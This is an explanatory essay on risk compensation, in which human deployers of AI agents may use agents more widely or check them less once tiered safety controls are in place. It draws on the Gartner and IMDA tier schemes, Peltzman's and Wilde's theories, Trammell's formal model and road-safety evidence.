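# Risk compensation by deployers under tiered controls on AI agents

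## Tiered controls on AI agents and the meaning of risk compensation

Risk compensation is riskier behaviour that people adopt because a safeguard has made an activity safer, or seems to have. A common example is a driver who goes faster in a car with better brakes. The idea also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Many organisations now sort their agents into tiers by risk, with light controls on the low tiers and heavy controls on the high ones. If the people who run the agents respond by using them more widely or checking them less, they lose part of the safety that the controls should provide.

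A hypothetical firm has two agents. One summarises contracts for employees who ask, and the other pays suppliers' invoices from the firm's bank account. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), a public notice from the business research company, places document summaries in the lowest of four levels. For that agent, the firm should limit the data it can reach, make users log in, keep a log of use, and run basic functional and security tests. The payments agent can move money, so it belongs at least two levels higher. A person there approves every action before the agent carries it out, and the firm adds strong security testing, an approval procedure with an audit trail, and an incident plan specific to that agent.

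The firm in this example is the deployer, which is the firm or person who puts an agent to work and sets its permissions. The developer makes the model that the agent runs on. Other companies between them supply platforms and tools, and one organisation can fill several of these roles, as described in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). People within a deployer also usually have different reasons to be careful. For example, the finance director who sets the payments agent's limits has different reasons from the clerk who approves its payments.

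### How current schemes assign a tier

Gartner sorts agents mainly by what they may do without a person.

| Level | What the agent may do | What Gartner asks of the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read defined data sources; only the user who asked sees the output | Scoped data access, user authentication, usage logs, basic tests |
| 2. Advise | Draft and recommend; people review all output and act on it themselves | Everything in Level 1, tests of accuracy and quality, training in how far to rely on the agent |
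| 3. Act with approval | Write data, send messages or change settings after a person approves each action | Strong security tests, approval workflows with audit trails, incident procedures for the agent |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act alone within set limits; people review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid rollback, automatic cut-offs, clear ownership |

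Gartner already expects people to respond to some of these controls. It warns that an agent's advice at Level 2 can anchor the reader's judgement, and that approvals at Level 3 can become less careful under time pressure or fatigue, "creating a false sense of safety".

In Singapore's framework, IMDA describes an agent by its action-space and its autonomy rather than assigning it to a fixed tier. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A software agent that can list files but needs approval to open one is low on both, while one that browses the web, writes code and releases it on its own is high on both. The deployer then judges how bad a failure would be in the particular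 use and how likely it is. Severity depends on factors such as the tolerance for error in that field, access to sensitive data, and whether anyone can undo the action. Likelihood rises with autonomy, the complexity of the task, and exposure to outside systems that might feed the agent hostile instructions. To illustrate severity, IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings, and it lists payments among the irreversible actions that call for a person's approval.

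Firms build their own tiers from such factors. IMDA describes the case of Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, which scored each type of internal IT request on three questions: how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into a tier where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30% went into a tier where the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security settings. Dayos assigns tiers to tasks rather than agents, so the same agent works under different controls depending on the request. The agent also reads each incoming request and judges how urgent and complex it is.

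A heavy control can work without frequent approval prompts, which ask a person to allow an agent's next action. IMDA also describes Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that runs an agent to handle the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, what expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one decision a month, and the control does not depend on anyone watching the agent in between.

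Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the person's side and name five roles that a user can take:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares both planning and execution with it.
- A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads.
- An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential.
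- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this by placing the same model, with the same tools, at all five levels. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency.

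The same level number can mean different things in these schemes. Level 4 is full autonomy in Gartner's scheme, but in Feng and colleagues' scheme it is the level at which the user acts as an approver. More important for risk compensation, a deployer can move an agent from one level to another by changing a setting. Feng and colleagues propose certificates, issued by an outside body, that would cap an agent's autonomy and need renewal when its tools or surroundings change. They also concede that the protection a level provides depends on the user, since an approver-level agent that can do something dangerous after a simple approval carries a risk close to that of an agent that never asks for approval.

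### What a light control can change, and what a heavy one can

A usage log on the contract summariser prevents very little harm, so it adds little protection that people could offset by taking less care. If a light control changes behaviour, it does so mainly because people read the label "low risk" as a sign of safety. An employee who learns that the firm has put the summariser in its lowest tier may stop checking the summaries against the contracts, or may start pasting the summaries into letters to clients. This is a lulling effect, a reduction in care caused by a label or device that suggests safety, whatever protection it gives.

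Some experimental evidence suggests that a signal of protection can increase risk-taking even when it provides no protection. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking and sensation-seeking, although the tasks held no danger that a helmet could reduce. However, these are test scores, and wearing a helmet is very different from seeing a tier label in a company's register of agents. It is unknown how strongly such a label would affect the behaviour of an accounts department.

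The label may also be right. If the summariser really is low-risk, employees who use it more because of the label are doing what the scheme's designers wanted. Wider use counts against the scheme only to the extent that it causes harm.

Heavy controls are harder to reason about because they provide protection but also impose a burden. A clerk who approves each payment catches some bad ones, but the work takes an afternoon. Compensation can follow if the finance director, knowing that somebody looks at every payment, lets the agent handle larger invoices and unfamiliar suppliers. The burden can also prompt avoidance, which means escaping a control because it is burdensome, by reclassifying the agent, splitting its work, switching the control off or going around it. For example, a manager might list the payments agent as one that only "advises", while staff carry out whatever it proposes without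 reading it.

Compensation and avoidance both raise risk, but they respond to different remedies. If the firm buys an approval screen that halves the clerk's review time and catches exactly as many errors, managers have less reason to avoid the control, but the finance director has as much reason as before to rely on it.

People can also compensate only for safeguards that they notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* notes that better brakes encourage people to drive faster, but shatterproof windscreens do not. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports the same dependence on perception in a laboratory experiment with virtual characters. Participants generally moved closer to a character who wore a mask, but those whose estimate of the infection risk stayed the same showed no credible change in distance.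 By analogy, an approval prompt that staff see forty times a day should lead to more compensation than a transfer limit hidden in the bank's software, though nobody seems to have tested this on agents.

### Responses that look like risk compensation

Several other things can make a safeguard less effective than expected. They are hard to tell apart without a closer look, because in each case the firm installs a control and the number of incidents barely falls.

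The concept closest to risk compensation is risk homeostasis. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, argued that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they accept. Aranguren and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the two ideas. By their definition, compensation occurs when one act lowers the objective probability of a bad event and induces another act that raises it. Homeostasis is a proposed psychological mechanism that might explain this behaviour. Most of the argument about deployers depends only on the behaviour, which can be observed even if the mechanism is in doubt.

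Automation complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor a system that usually works. For example, a clerk who has approved five hundred correct payments by an agent only glances at the next one. The clerk has not decided to accept more risk. The agent's good record causes the complacency, so it can set in even where the firm has added no new safeguard.

Moral hazard is reduced care by someone who does not bear the full cost of the harm. If an insurer refunds mistaken payments, the finance director may loosen the limits while believing that mistakes are as likely as before. Insurers can counteract this by demanding precautions. In the model in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance improves safety overall only where those efforts outweigh the carelessness that the cover produces.

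Crowding out requires a second party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer who builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets a weak minimum level of safety that binds only the specialist, the developer can spend less on safety and rely on the specialist to make up the difference, because the law now requires the specialist to reach the minimum. Under a wide range of assumptions, the finished product is less safe than it would have been without the rule. In this model, the loss of safety occurs entirely upstream of users, who do not become more reckless.

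The economist Philip Trammell makes the same distinction in *notes on risk compensation*, an online essay that uses AI as its running example. Trammell calls it crowding out when safety work by outsiders leads an AI lab to do less of its own, and risk compensation when it leads the lab to build more capable systems or deploy them more widely. A deployer who cuts back its own checks after the developer adds a safeguard is an example of crowding out in Trammell's terms. Aranguren and colleagues use a broader definition of risk compensation that would include this case, since it covers any precaution that leads someone to relax another. The choice of term matters little when counting harm, because the deployer has reduced its checks whichever term is used.

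### The offset share

People who argue about risk compensation often argue about whether it exists, when the useful question is how much of the gain it eats. The offset share puts a number on that:

offset share = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ fall expected if behaviour stayed fixed)

Suppose the payments agent causes 100 incidents a year, and the firm adds a control that should reduce them to 40 if everyone behaves as before. A year later the count is 55. Incidents have fallen by 45 instead of the expected 60, so the offset share, the fraction of the expected reduction lost to changes in behaviour, is 1 − 45/60, or 25%.

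A share of 0 means no offset. A share of 1 means the control has achieved nothing, as strict risk homeostasis predicts. A share above 1 means the control has made matters worse. If the count had risen to 110, for example, the share would be 1 + 10/60, or about 117%. This is a serious possibility in theory. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) derives the exact conditions for this and finds, perhaps counterintuitively, that stronger risk aversion makes the offset relatively larger. The share can also fall below 0 if a safeguard reminds people of the danger and they become more careful.

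The expected fall is the difficult term in the formula because nobody observes it. Suppose the engineers were too optimistic, and the control would have cut incidents only to 50 if behaviour had not changed. The true offset share is then 1 − 45/50, or 10%. Of the 15 incidents that the control was expected to prevent but didn't, ten are due to the control being weaker than the engineers estimated and five to changes in behaviour. An analyst who trusts the engineers' figure will attribute all 15 to staff behaviour.

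The measured offset also depends on what a study counts. Suppose those 100 incidents came from 1,000 payments, and the control cut the error rate from 10% to 4%, as expected. In response, the firm gave the agent 1,375 payments the next year, which at 4% produced 55 incidents instead of the expected 40. The offset is 25% if measured by the agent's total incidents, but zero if measured per payment. Suppose also that clerks used to make the extra 375 payments by hand and got 4% of them wrong, adding 15 incidents that weren't in the agent's log. Incidents across the whole firm then fell from 115 to 55, exactly as expected, so the firm-wide offset is also zero. A study that counts only agents' incidents will find risk compensation wherever agents take over work from people who also make errors.

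No published study appears to have measured this share for a tier scheme. Any estimate for deployers of agents has to come from a model, another field such as road safety, or records of how people use agents, which seldom include any harm that resulted.

### Where deployers can adjust

A deployer that feels safer can take on more risk in four ways. It can run more agents or give more work to the ones it has. It can widen their permissions, for instance by letting the summariser email its summaries to clients. It can set them harder tasks, such as disputed invoices instead of routine ones. It can also check them less.

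Economists who study accident law divide such choices into activity level, meaning how much of something a person does, and care level, meaning how much precaution they take each time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* illustrates the distinction with miles driven and caution per mile. The number of agents is clearly a matter of activity, and checking is a matter of care. Permissions and task difficulty do not fit neatly into either category, because a firm that grants broader permissions or assigns harder tasks may handle the same number of jobs with the same checks, yet each job can go wrong in a worse way.

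Developers adjust much the same controls when they want less risk. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports on how 35 of them limit the dangers of their agent products. Seven made users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. Eight restricted its tools, five scaled back what they expected it to do, and 14 built in checks on whether it had done the job correctly. These figures describe developers tightening limits, so they suggest where to look for risk compensation but are not evidence that deployers loosen the same limits once they feel safe.

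A researcher who measures only how often people use an agent could easily miss a change in how carefully they use it. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studied people who could manage records themselves or ask an assistant by chat, and ranked the operations by how much damage they could do. Deleting records, the most destructive operation, drew more chat requests on average than updating them (0.386 against 0.250), though one would expect fewer if people kept risky jobs away from the assistant. This comparison is only descriptive, and use depended more on the user than on the task. One explanation in the paper is that people respond to risk by using the assistant more carefully, not less often. If so, a safeguard could make people less careful without changing how often they use the assistant.

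Some adjustments move work out of the tier altogether. *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, describes three ways in which people might cancel a change in the risk of their surroundings: behaving differently within them, switching to another mode, or avoiding the physical risk. The paper says this model has little empirical support so far, but it is still a useful warning that incident counts for a single tier can mislead. If the firm moves its difficult invoices from the supervised agent to an old script that no one monitors, incidents in the top tier will fall, but the firm will be no safer.

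### The competing views

Economists who follow Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of car safety rules gave risk compensation its other name, the Peltzman effect, expect deployers to take on more risky activity when safeguards make it less dangerous. Many injury researchers reply that people do adjust, but that this usually offsets only a modest part of the safety gain. Advocates of proportionate controls, which get stricter as an agent's risk rises, hold that a single set of rules for every agent distorts behaviour more than tiers do. Critics of light tiers worry that a "low risk" label will lead deployers to use agents for work that nobody has assessed, while critics of heavy tiers expect the main loss to come from firms that keep their agents out of those tiers. Researchers who study attention doubt that reduced care is much of a choice, since a reviewer who almost never sees an error will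 stop looking for one.

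## The economic case that deployers offset controls

### Safety as a lower price for risk

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety devices. Engineers estimated how many lives the devices would save by assuming that people would drive exactly as before. Sam Peltzman rejected that assumption, arguing that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and anything else that makes a trip quicker or more enjoyable at some risk. The LibreTexts chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* compares a safety device to a price cut. Extra speed carries less expected harm in a safer car, so drivers should choose more of it, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*,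 credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with the first version of this idea, in 1970, and Peltzman with a fuller one.

A finance director who decides how much work to give a payments agent faces a similar choice. Letting the agent handle larger invoices and unfamiliar suppliers saves the clerks time but raises the chance of paying a fraudster. If the firm adds an approval step that catches half of the bad payments, that added risk halves. Some jobs that weren't worth the risk before are now worth it, and a director who notices this can give the agent more work without becoming any more reckless.

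A control can reduce total harm even if it leads deployers to use an agent more. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson points out that when the price of a good falls, people buy more of it but do not necessarily spend more on it. Total harm from an agent is similar to total spending, because it is the harm per payment multiplied by the number of payments. Suppose a control halves the harm per payment. If the firm then gives the agent 40% more payments, total harm falls by 30% instead of 50%, so the offset share is 40%. If the number of payments doubles, the offset share is 100%, and if it more than doubles, total harm rises above its original level.

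Henderson also argues that more intense driving is itself a benefit, if only because it saves time. A firm that gives a safer agent more work likewise gets something in return for the risk. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on who bears that risk. The finance director counts the firm's losses, but may not count those of a supplier whose bank details the agent leaks.

The LibreTexts chapter includes a worked example in which drivers offset the whole safety gain. Intensity equals the car's safety level multiplied by the accident risk that the driver accepts, and the driver's satisfaction equals intensity multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident. At a safety level of 1, the driver does best with an accident risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The risk is unrealistically high to make the graphs easy to read.) If the safety level doubles, an engineer who assumes that intensity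 stays at 0.5 will predict a risk of 25%. The driver instead doubles intensity to 1 and keeps the risk at 50%, because two effects cancel out. Each unit of intensity now carries less risk, which encourages the driver to accept more risk in exchange for more intensity, but the driver is also better off overall and uses part of that gain to be safer. With other preferences, one effect could outweigh the other, so theory alone cannot determine the size of the offset.

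*Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found US evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the safety rules came in. A journal article by Peltzman from the same year estimated that this offset virtually all of the safety gain, a figure that later researchers dispute. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the research "a primitive piece of work", but added that its critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response in particular cases. Peltzman expects some response because regulation stops people from doing what they want to do without changing their incentive to do it, and this reasoning applies well beyond cars.

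### A target level of risk

Gerald Wilde's *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) makes a stronger claim, concluding that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The entry on the theory in *Accident Models* (2011), part of the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares this target level to a thermostat setting. A draught may cool the house for a while, but the heating comes on and brings the average temperature back. In the same way, people compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and become more or less careful until the two match. The resulting accidents then change how much risk they perceive, often after a delay. Under this theory, a new safeguard has only a temporary effect unless it changes the target.

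The entry illustrates this with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers held back only by concern for their health smoke twice as much, so their risk stays the same. Fewer people quit and more start, so smoking deaths rise. People then give up other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, which returns total deaths roughly to their original level. A safer agent could have similar effects within a firm. Teams that already use it would give it more work, and departments that had avoided agents would adopt one.

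Peltzman and Wilde agree that people will offset some of the protection by taking more risk, but they disagree about what stays constant. In Peltzman's theory, drivers' choices determine risk along with speed and enjoyment, and a safety improvement can leave risk lower, unchanged or higher. In Wilde's theory, people hold risk steady, so the offset share must be 1 in the long run. But Wilde's claim is about accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, so accidents per kilometre can still fall. For agents, this means a control could permanently reduce errors per payment while yearly losses gradually returned to their old level.

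The two theories also imply different remedies. If Peltzman is right, a better safeguard may well help, and researchers can estimate how much. If Wilde is right, a better approval screen will not reduce a firm's losses for long. The firm would instead have to change what its staff gain or lose by taking risks, for example by rewarding departments that go a year without an incident.

In practice, the theories can be hard to tell apart. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, people set their target at the level of risk where they expect the greatest overall benefit. A safeguard that lets a firm do much more with an agent could change those benefits and so move the target, and Wilde's theory would then no longer predict a full offset. The theory also relies on accidents to correct people's estimates of risk. A country's road users have many accidents to learn from, but a firm whose payments agent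 makes one serious mistake in five years has few, and could misjudge the risk for a long time.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, applies a version of Wilde's idea to AI. It warns that safety features can lead operators to behave more riskily, because they use the technology "to equalize their risk tolerance". The argument comes from road safety and is not based on measurements of people who operate AI systems. The paper recommends that regulation help deployers perceive risks and act on them, which makes sense under either theory.

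### Trammell's model

Philip Trammell's model of risk compensation shows that offsetting can go further than Wilde predicted, even if nobody has a target level of risk. Trammell models an AI lab, but notes that the same mathematics applies to anyone who deploys something that might lead to a fixed bad outcome. The model can therefore describe a firm that deploys a payments agent.

People outside the firm first settle the amount of safety work, S. The firm then chooses C, which is how far it pushes the system, including how capable the agent is and how widely the firm uses it. The firm does no safety work of its own, so crowding out cannot occur, and any offset must come from a higher C. The chance of avoiding disaster, which Trammell calls survival, is

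P = exp(−C/S)

The probability of survival is 1 when C is 0 and falls as the firm pushes the system harder. It falls more slowly when S is large.

The firm's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster and C + k if there isn't. Trammell measures C in units of the firm's own benefit, so one more unit of C adds exactly one unit to the payoff. The constant k is the value to the firm of not using the system, compared with suffering the disaster. A firm that can go back to paying invoices by hand has a positive k. (Strictly, C = 0 is the greatest use that carries no risk, which for some systems is more than none.)

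The firm chooses C to maximise its expected payoff:

P(C + k) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The derivative of this with respect to C is

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

In the bracket, 1 is the benefit from a little more use, and (C + k)/S is the cost of putting the whole payoff at slightly greater risk. The firm does best where the two are equal, so C + k = S, which gives

C = S − k

If S is less than k, the bracket is negative for every positive C, and the firm sets C to 0. Otherwise, substituting the best C into the formula for survival gives

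P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S))

Safety work, S, now affects the chance of survival only through k/S. If k is 0, that chance is exp(−1), or about 37%, regardless of S. This is the full offset that Wilde predicted, although the firm here maximizes its expected payoff and has no target level of risk. If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work makes disaster more likely. More safety work improves the chance of survival only if k is negative, which means that the firm considers going without the system worse than the disaster.

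These results do not depend entirely on the formula for survival. For example, Trammell finds that when k is 0 and P = 1 − C²/S, survival stays at two thirds whatever the value of S. In both cases, extra safety work raises the chance of survival more under heavy use than under light use, which makes heavy use more attractive.

In the model so far, a firm that ignores the danger can always gain by pushing the system harder. Trammell considers this unrealistic and adds a cap on C, equal to the level the firm would choose if safety were no concern. For example, a firm has a limited number of invoices to pay. The following table shows the firm's choices when k = 1 and the cap is 3.

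| Safety work, S | Firm's choice, C | Survival, P | Firm's expected payoff, P(C + k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 3 (it would choose 7 without the cap) | 0.69 | 2.75 |

When S rises from 1 to 2, the firm starts using the system in a way that could cause a disaster. Trammell compares this to the history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

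When safety work (S) doubles from 2 to 4, use (C) triples from 1 to 3. The firm raises C until one more unit would increase its payoff by the same proportion as it reduces survival. Those proportions are 1/(C + k) and 1/S, so the firm chooses C = S − k, where k is fixed at 1. Survival falls because use grows by a larger proportion than safety work.

When S rises from 4 to 8, the firm gains nothing by pushing the system beyond 3, so it keeps C the same and all the extra safety work goes toward improving survival.

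The offset share therefore varies widely with the level of safety. If the firm had kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the chance of disaster would have fallen from 39% to 22%. Instead it rose to 53%, an offset share of about 178%. Between S = 4 and S = 8 the share is zero, although the firm's preferences are the same. The chance of survival does not return to its original 61% until S reaches 6, so a safety programme that raised S from 2 to 5 and stopped there would leave the firm in more danger than before.

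The firm's expected payoff still rises at every step, so it has no reason to object to this kind of offset, unlike people who would suffer from the disaster without sharing in the benefits.

Trammell acknowledges that the abrupt change at the cap is artificial. Benefits usually tail off gradually, so even a firm close to the cap would respond a little to better safety.

### When a large offset is likely

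Based on the model, Trammell expects that more safety work will typically make disaster more likely if two conditions hold. The deployer must prefer going without the system to suffering the disaster, and fear of disaster must be keeping use far below the level the deployer would otherwise choose.

Most firms probably meet the first condition, since they can go back to doing the work another way. In the model, a careful firm with a high k starts with a better chance of survival because it holds back. As safety work increases, it holds back less, and without a cap its chance of survival falls towards 37%, the chance for a firm whose k is 0. This resembles Hause's finding that stronger risk aversion makes the offset relatively larger.

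Trammell illustrates the second condition with heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol, apparently because its danger puts most people off. Trammell thinks that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would cause more deaths than alcohol does today. Commercial airlines, by contrast, have little reason to offset further safety improvements, because passengers would gain little from a recklessly flown plane.

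One commenter on Trammell's essay doubts that AI developers meet this condition. If they are already moving about as fast as they can, a safety improvement cannot encourage them to go faster, and safety work is simply good. Trammell mostly agrees that this was true at the time of writing, when AI systems were "neither very capable nor very dangerous". But if later systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks, Trammell expects developers to stop well short of what they would otherwise want, which would leave much more room for offsetting.

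That exchange was about AI labs, and deployers may be in a different position. A bank shows the kind of restraint Trammell describes if it could save money by giving an agent access to its payment system but refuses because it fears fraud. Records of how people use agents give some evidence of how many deployers hold back in this way.

The effect of a new control also depends on why the agent was limited. If the finance director limits the payments agent out of fear, the director may raise the limit once an approval step is added. If an outside body sets the limit and does not change it, the limit works like the cap in the model. The firm then cannot raise the limit to offset the approval step, so the step makes payments safer.

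Trammell does not claim to know how large the effect is for AI, and suspects it is only partial in most fields. One reason is that people take time to respond and are safer in the meantime. The delay also makes an offset easy to miss. A firm that evaluates a control after three months may find that incidents have halved, because its managers haven't yet given the agent more work.

### Extending the model to two tiers

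Trammell's model has one system and one level of safety, so applying it to tiers takes some guesswork. The contract summariser in the low tier is probably close to its cap, because employees already use it about as much as they want to. They have little restraint to give up, and the summariser's light controls barely change S.

Trammell also considers deployers who misjudge how safe a system is and choose C according to the safety they perceive, so the model can represent the lulling effect of a low-tier label. Suppose the firm in the table has an S of 2, but a reassuring label leads it to believe that S is 4. It triples its use, as it would after a real improvement, but survival falls to 22% rather than the 47% that a real improvement would give. A light tier could have this effect if someone placed a dangerous agent in it by mistake. Conversely, if the assessment shows the finance director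 that the payments agent is more dangerous than anyone thought, the director has a reason to use it less.

The payments agent in the high tier seems more likely to meet both of Trammell's conditions. The director would give it every invoice if it never made mistakes, and a large fraudulent payment would be much worse than going back to manual work. Heavy controls increase S, but the clerk's time spent on approval also adds to the cost of each payment. Wider use becomes safer but more expensive, so the agent's workload could rise or fall. Making controls less of a burden could therefore produce a larger offset, because a cheap safeguard that was equally effective would not add this cost.

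The high tier's cost encourages a firm to avoid it, but a firm that trusts the tier may also use it for tasks it would never have given to an agent before, as when S rises from 1 to 2 in the table. The firm could then have more incidents than when people did those tasks, even if every agent in the high tier complied with its controls.

### What competition adds

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems when companies compete. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Robert Trager, imagines that every company knows about a breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheaper to align with human values. Each company can keep its system's performance the same and enjoy the extra safety, or accept more risk in exchange for better performance, which helps it beat its rivals. If they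 all choose performance, competition can cancel out the entire safety gain.

This model also has a limit that works like Trammell's cap: a performance boundary at which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary, in which case any safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety stop short of it, and a small improvement may encourage them to take more risk. Total safety may then not rise until alignment becomes cheap enough for these companies to reach the boundary.

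As in Trammell's table, a large improvement can succeed where a small one fails. But Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Trammell's model, in which a safety improvement can increase risk, has a single actor and different assumptions, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together they show that whether the offset exceeds 100% depends heavily on the model's setup.

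The companies in that model develop AI, but deployers compete as well. A retailer whose rival lets an agent set prices without approval may feel pressure to do the same. Trammell compares stock-car racing with ordinary driving to show why such pressure matters. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, and so has a strong reason to turn extra safety into speed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) similarly concludes that when states race to adopt a dangerous military technology, the race is usually more dangerous if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. By analogy, the retailer may offset controls more than a firm that uses an agent to file its expenses.

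Lower costs can also make competitors less safe. In the model that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, develop, each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The result depends on three quantities:

- α is how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it.
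- β is how strongly performance responds to the computing power spent on it.
- θ is how strongly higher performance reduces safety.

If a competitor multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θβ is greater than α, safety falls even though the competitor spends more on it. Cheaper computing power then makes a disaster more likely if the competitors are identical. With α and β both at 0.5, this happens whenever θ is above 1. A large enough subsidy to one competitor makes a disaster less likely, because a company that is almost certain to win can concentrate on safety.

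Jensen and colleagues mention a choice closer to a deployer's, which is whether to allow a car's self-driving mode only on highways or also on city streets. They expect the wider use to make any given level of safety more expensive. Similarly, as agents become cheaper to run, a deployer could spend more on checks every year and still not keep up with the growth in its agents' work.

Competition can even make safety warnings increase the risk of an accident. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a firm whose report of a hazard directly reduces this risk but may also lead a rival to step up its own pursuit, which increases it. If a warning reduces the risk by 1 percentage point and the rival's response adds 4, warnings increase the risk on balance when the rival responds more than a quarter of the time. In this model, a subsidy for reporting hazards can reduce risk up to a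 point, but in some conditions any subsidy makes accidents more likely. The model covers two competing firms and is relevant to tier schemes only where deployers share incident reports with competitors.

### Delaying the first failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures for advanced AI could be harmful even if people stay just as careful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so it would make the fall worse. Their argument about AI has four premises: a serious failure will happen; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be; safety measures delay that failure until AI is more powerful; and people should not do what they expect to make things worse. The most direct reply is to reject the first premise on the grounds that safety could improve faster than the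 danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision while causing damage does not. Their argument concerns failures that kill at least 10,000 people, and they exempt ordinary precautions such as aircraft maintenance checklists. Their second premise also fits many deployed agents poorly, because a payments agent with a fixed transfer limit can lose no more in one transfer in its fifth year than in its first. The argument is stronger if the firm raises the limit after each year without an incident, because the longer the controls prevent the first serious mistake, the larger it will be.

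## The case that offsetting is usually small, and the measurements behind it

Many injury researchers accept that people respond to safeguards but doubt that the response is large. Vrolix (2006) reviewed the road safety literature in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* and concluded that behaviour changes usually reduce the gains from a safety programme without eliminating them. Most estimates put the loss below half of the expected gain, though a few are much higher.

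Sceptics accept that risk compensation can reduce a safeguard's benefit, but they consider it a poor reason to withhold the safeguard, because a partial offset still leaves some of the gain.

If offsetting removes a third of a safeguard's benefit, the burden per prevented incident rises by half, which matters if the burden is substantial. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) argues that US states made seat belts compulsory too quickly. Policymakers believed that belts cut the risk of death by 40% to 60%, but the real benefit was smaller, and in 1995 about a third of motorists still disliked belts enough not to wear them.

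### Whether risk returns to a fixed level

Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts a full offset in the long run, has drawn the most criticism. Wilde relied partly on a trial in Munich, where researchers followed part of a taxi fleet for three years. Half of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, and the taxis were otherwise identical. Those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wilde concluded that their drivers trusted the brakes and took more risks.

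Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, cite a finding that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes left less room behind the vehicle in front. They also mention that the brakes' poor safety record may be due to many drivers not using them properly. If so, some of the missing safety benefit comes from improper use rather than riskier driving.

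Wilde's other well-known example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Traffic deaths dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier trend within one to two years, depending on the account. Wilde argued that the change frightened drivers into taking more care until they found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel at risk, but weak evidence that lasting safety gains disappear, because the switch didn't make the roads permanently safer. Once Swedes were used to driving on the right, the roads were presumably about as dangerous as before, so almost any theory would predict that deaths would return to their earlier trend.

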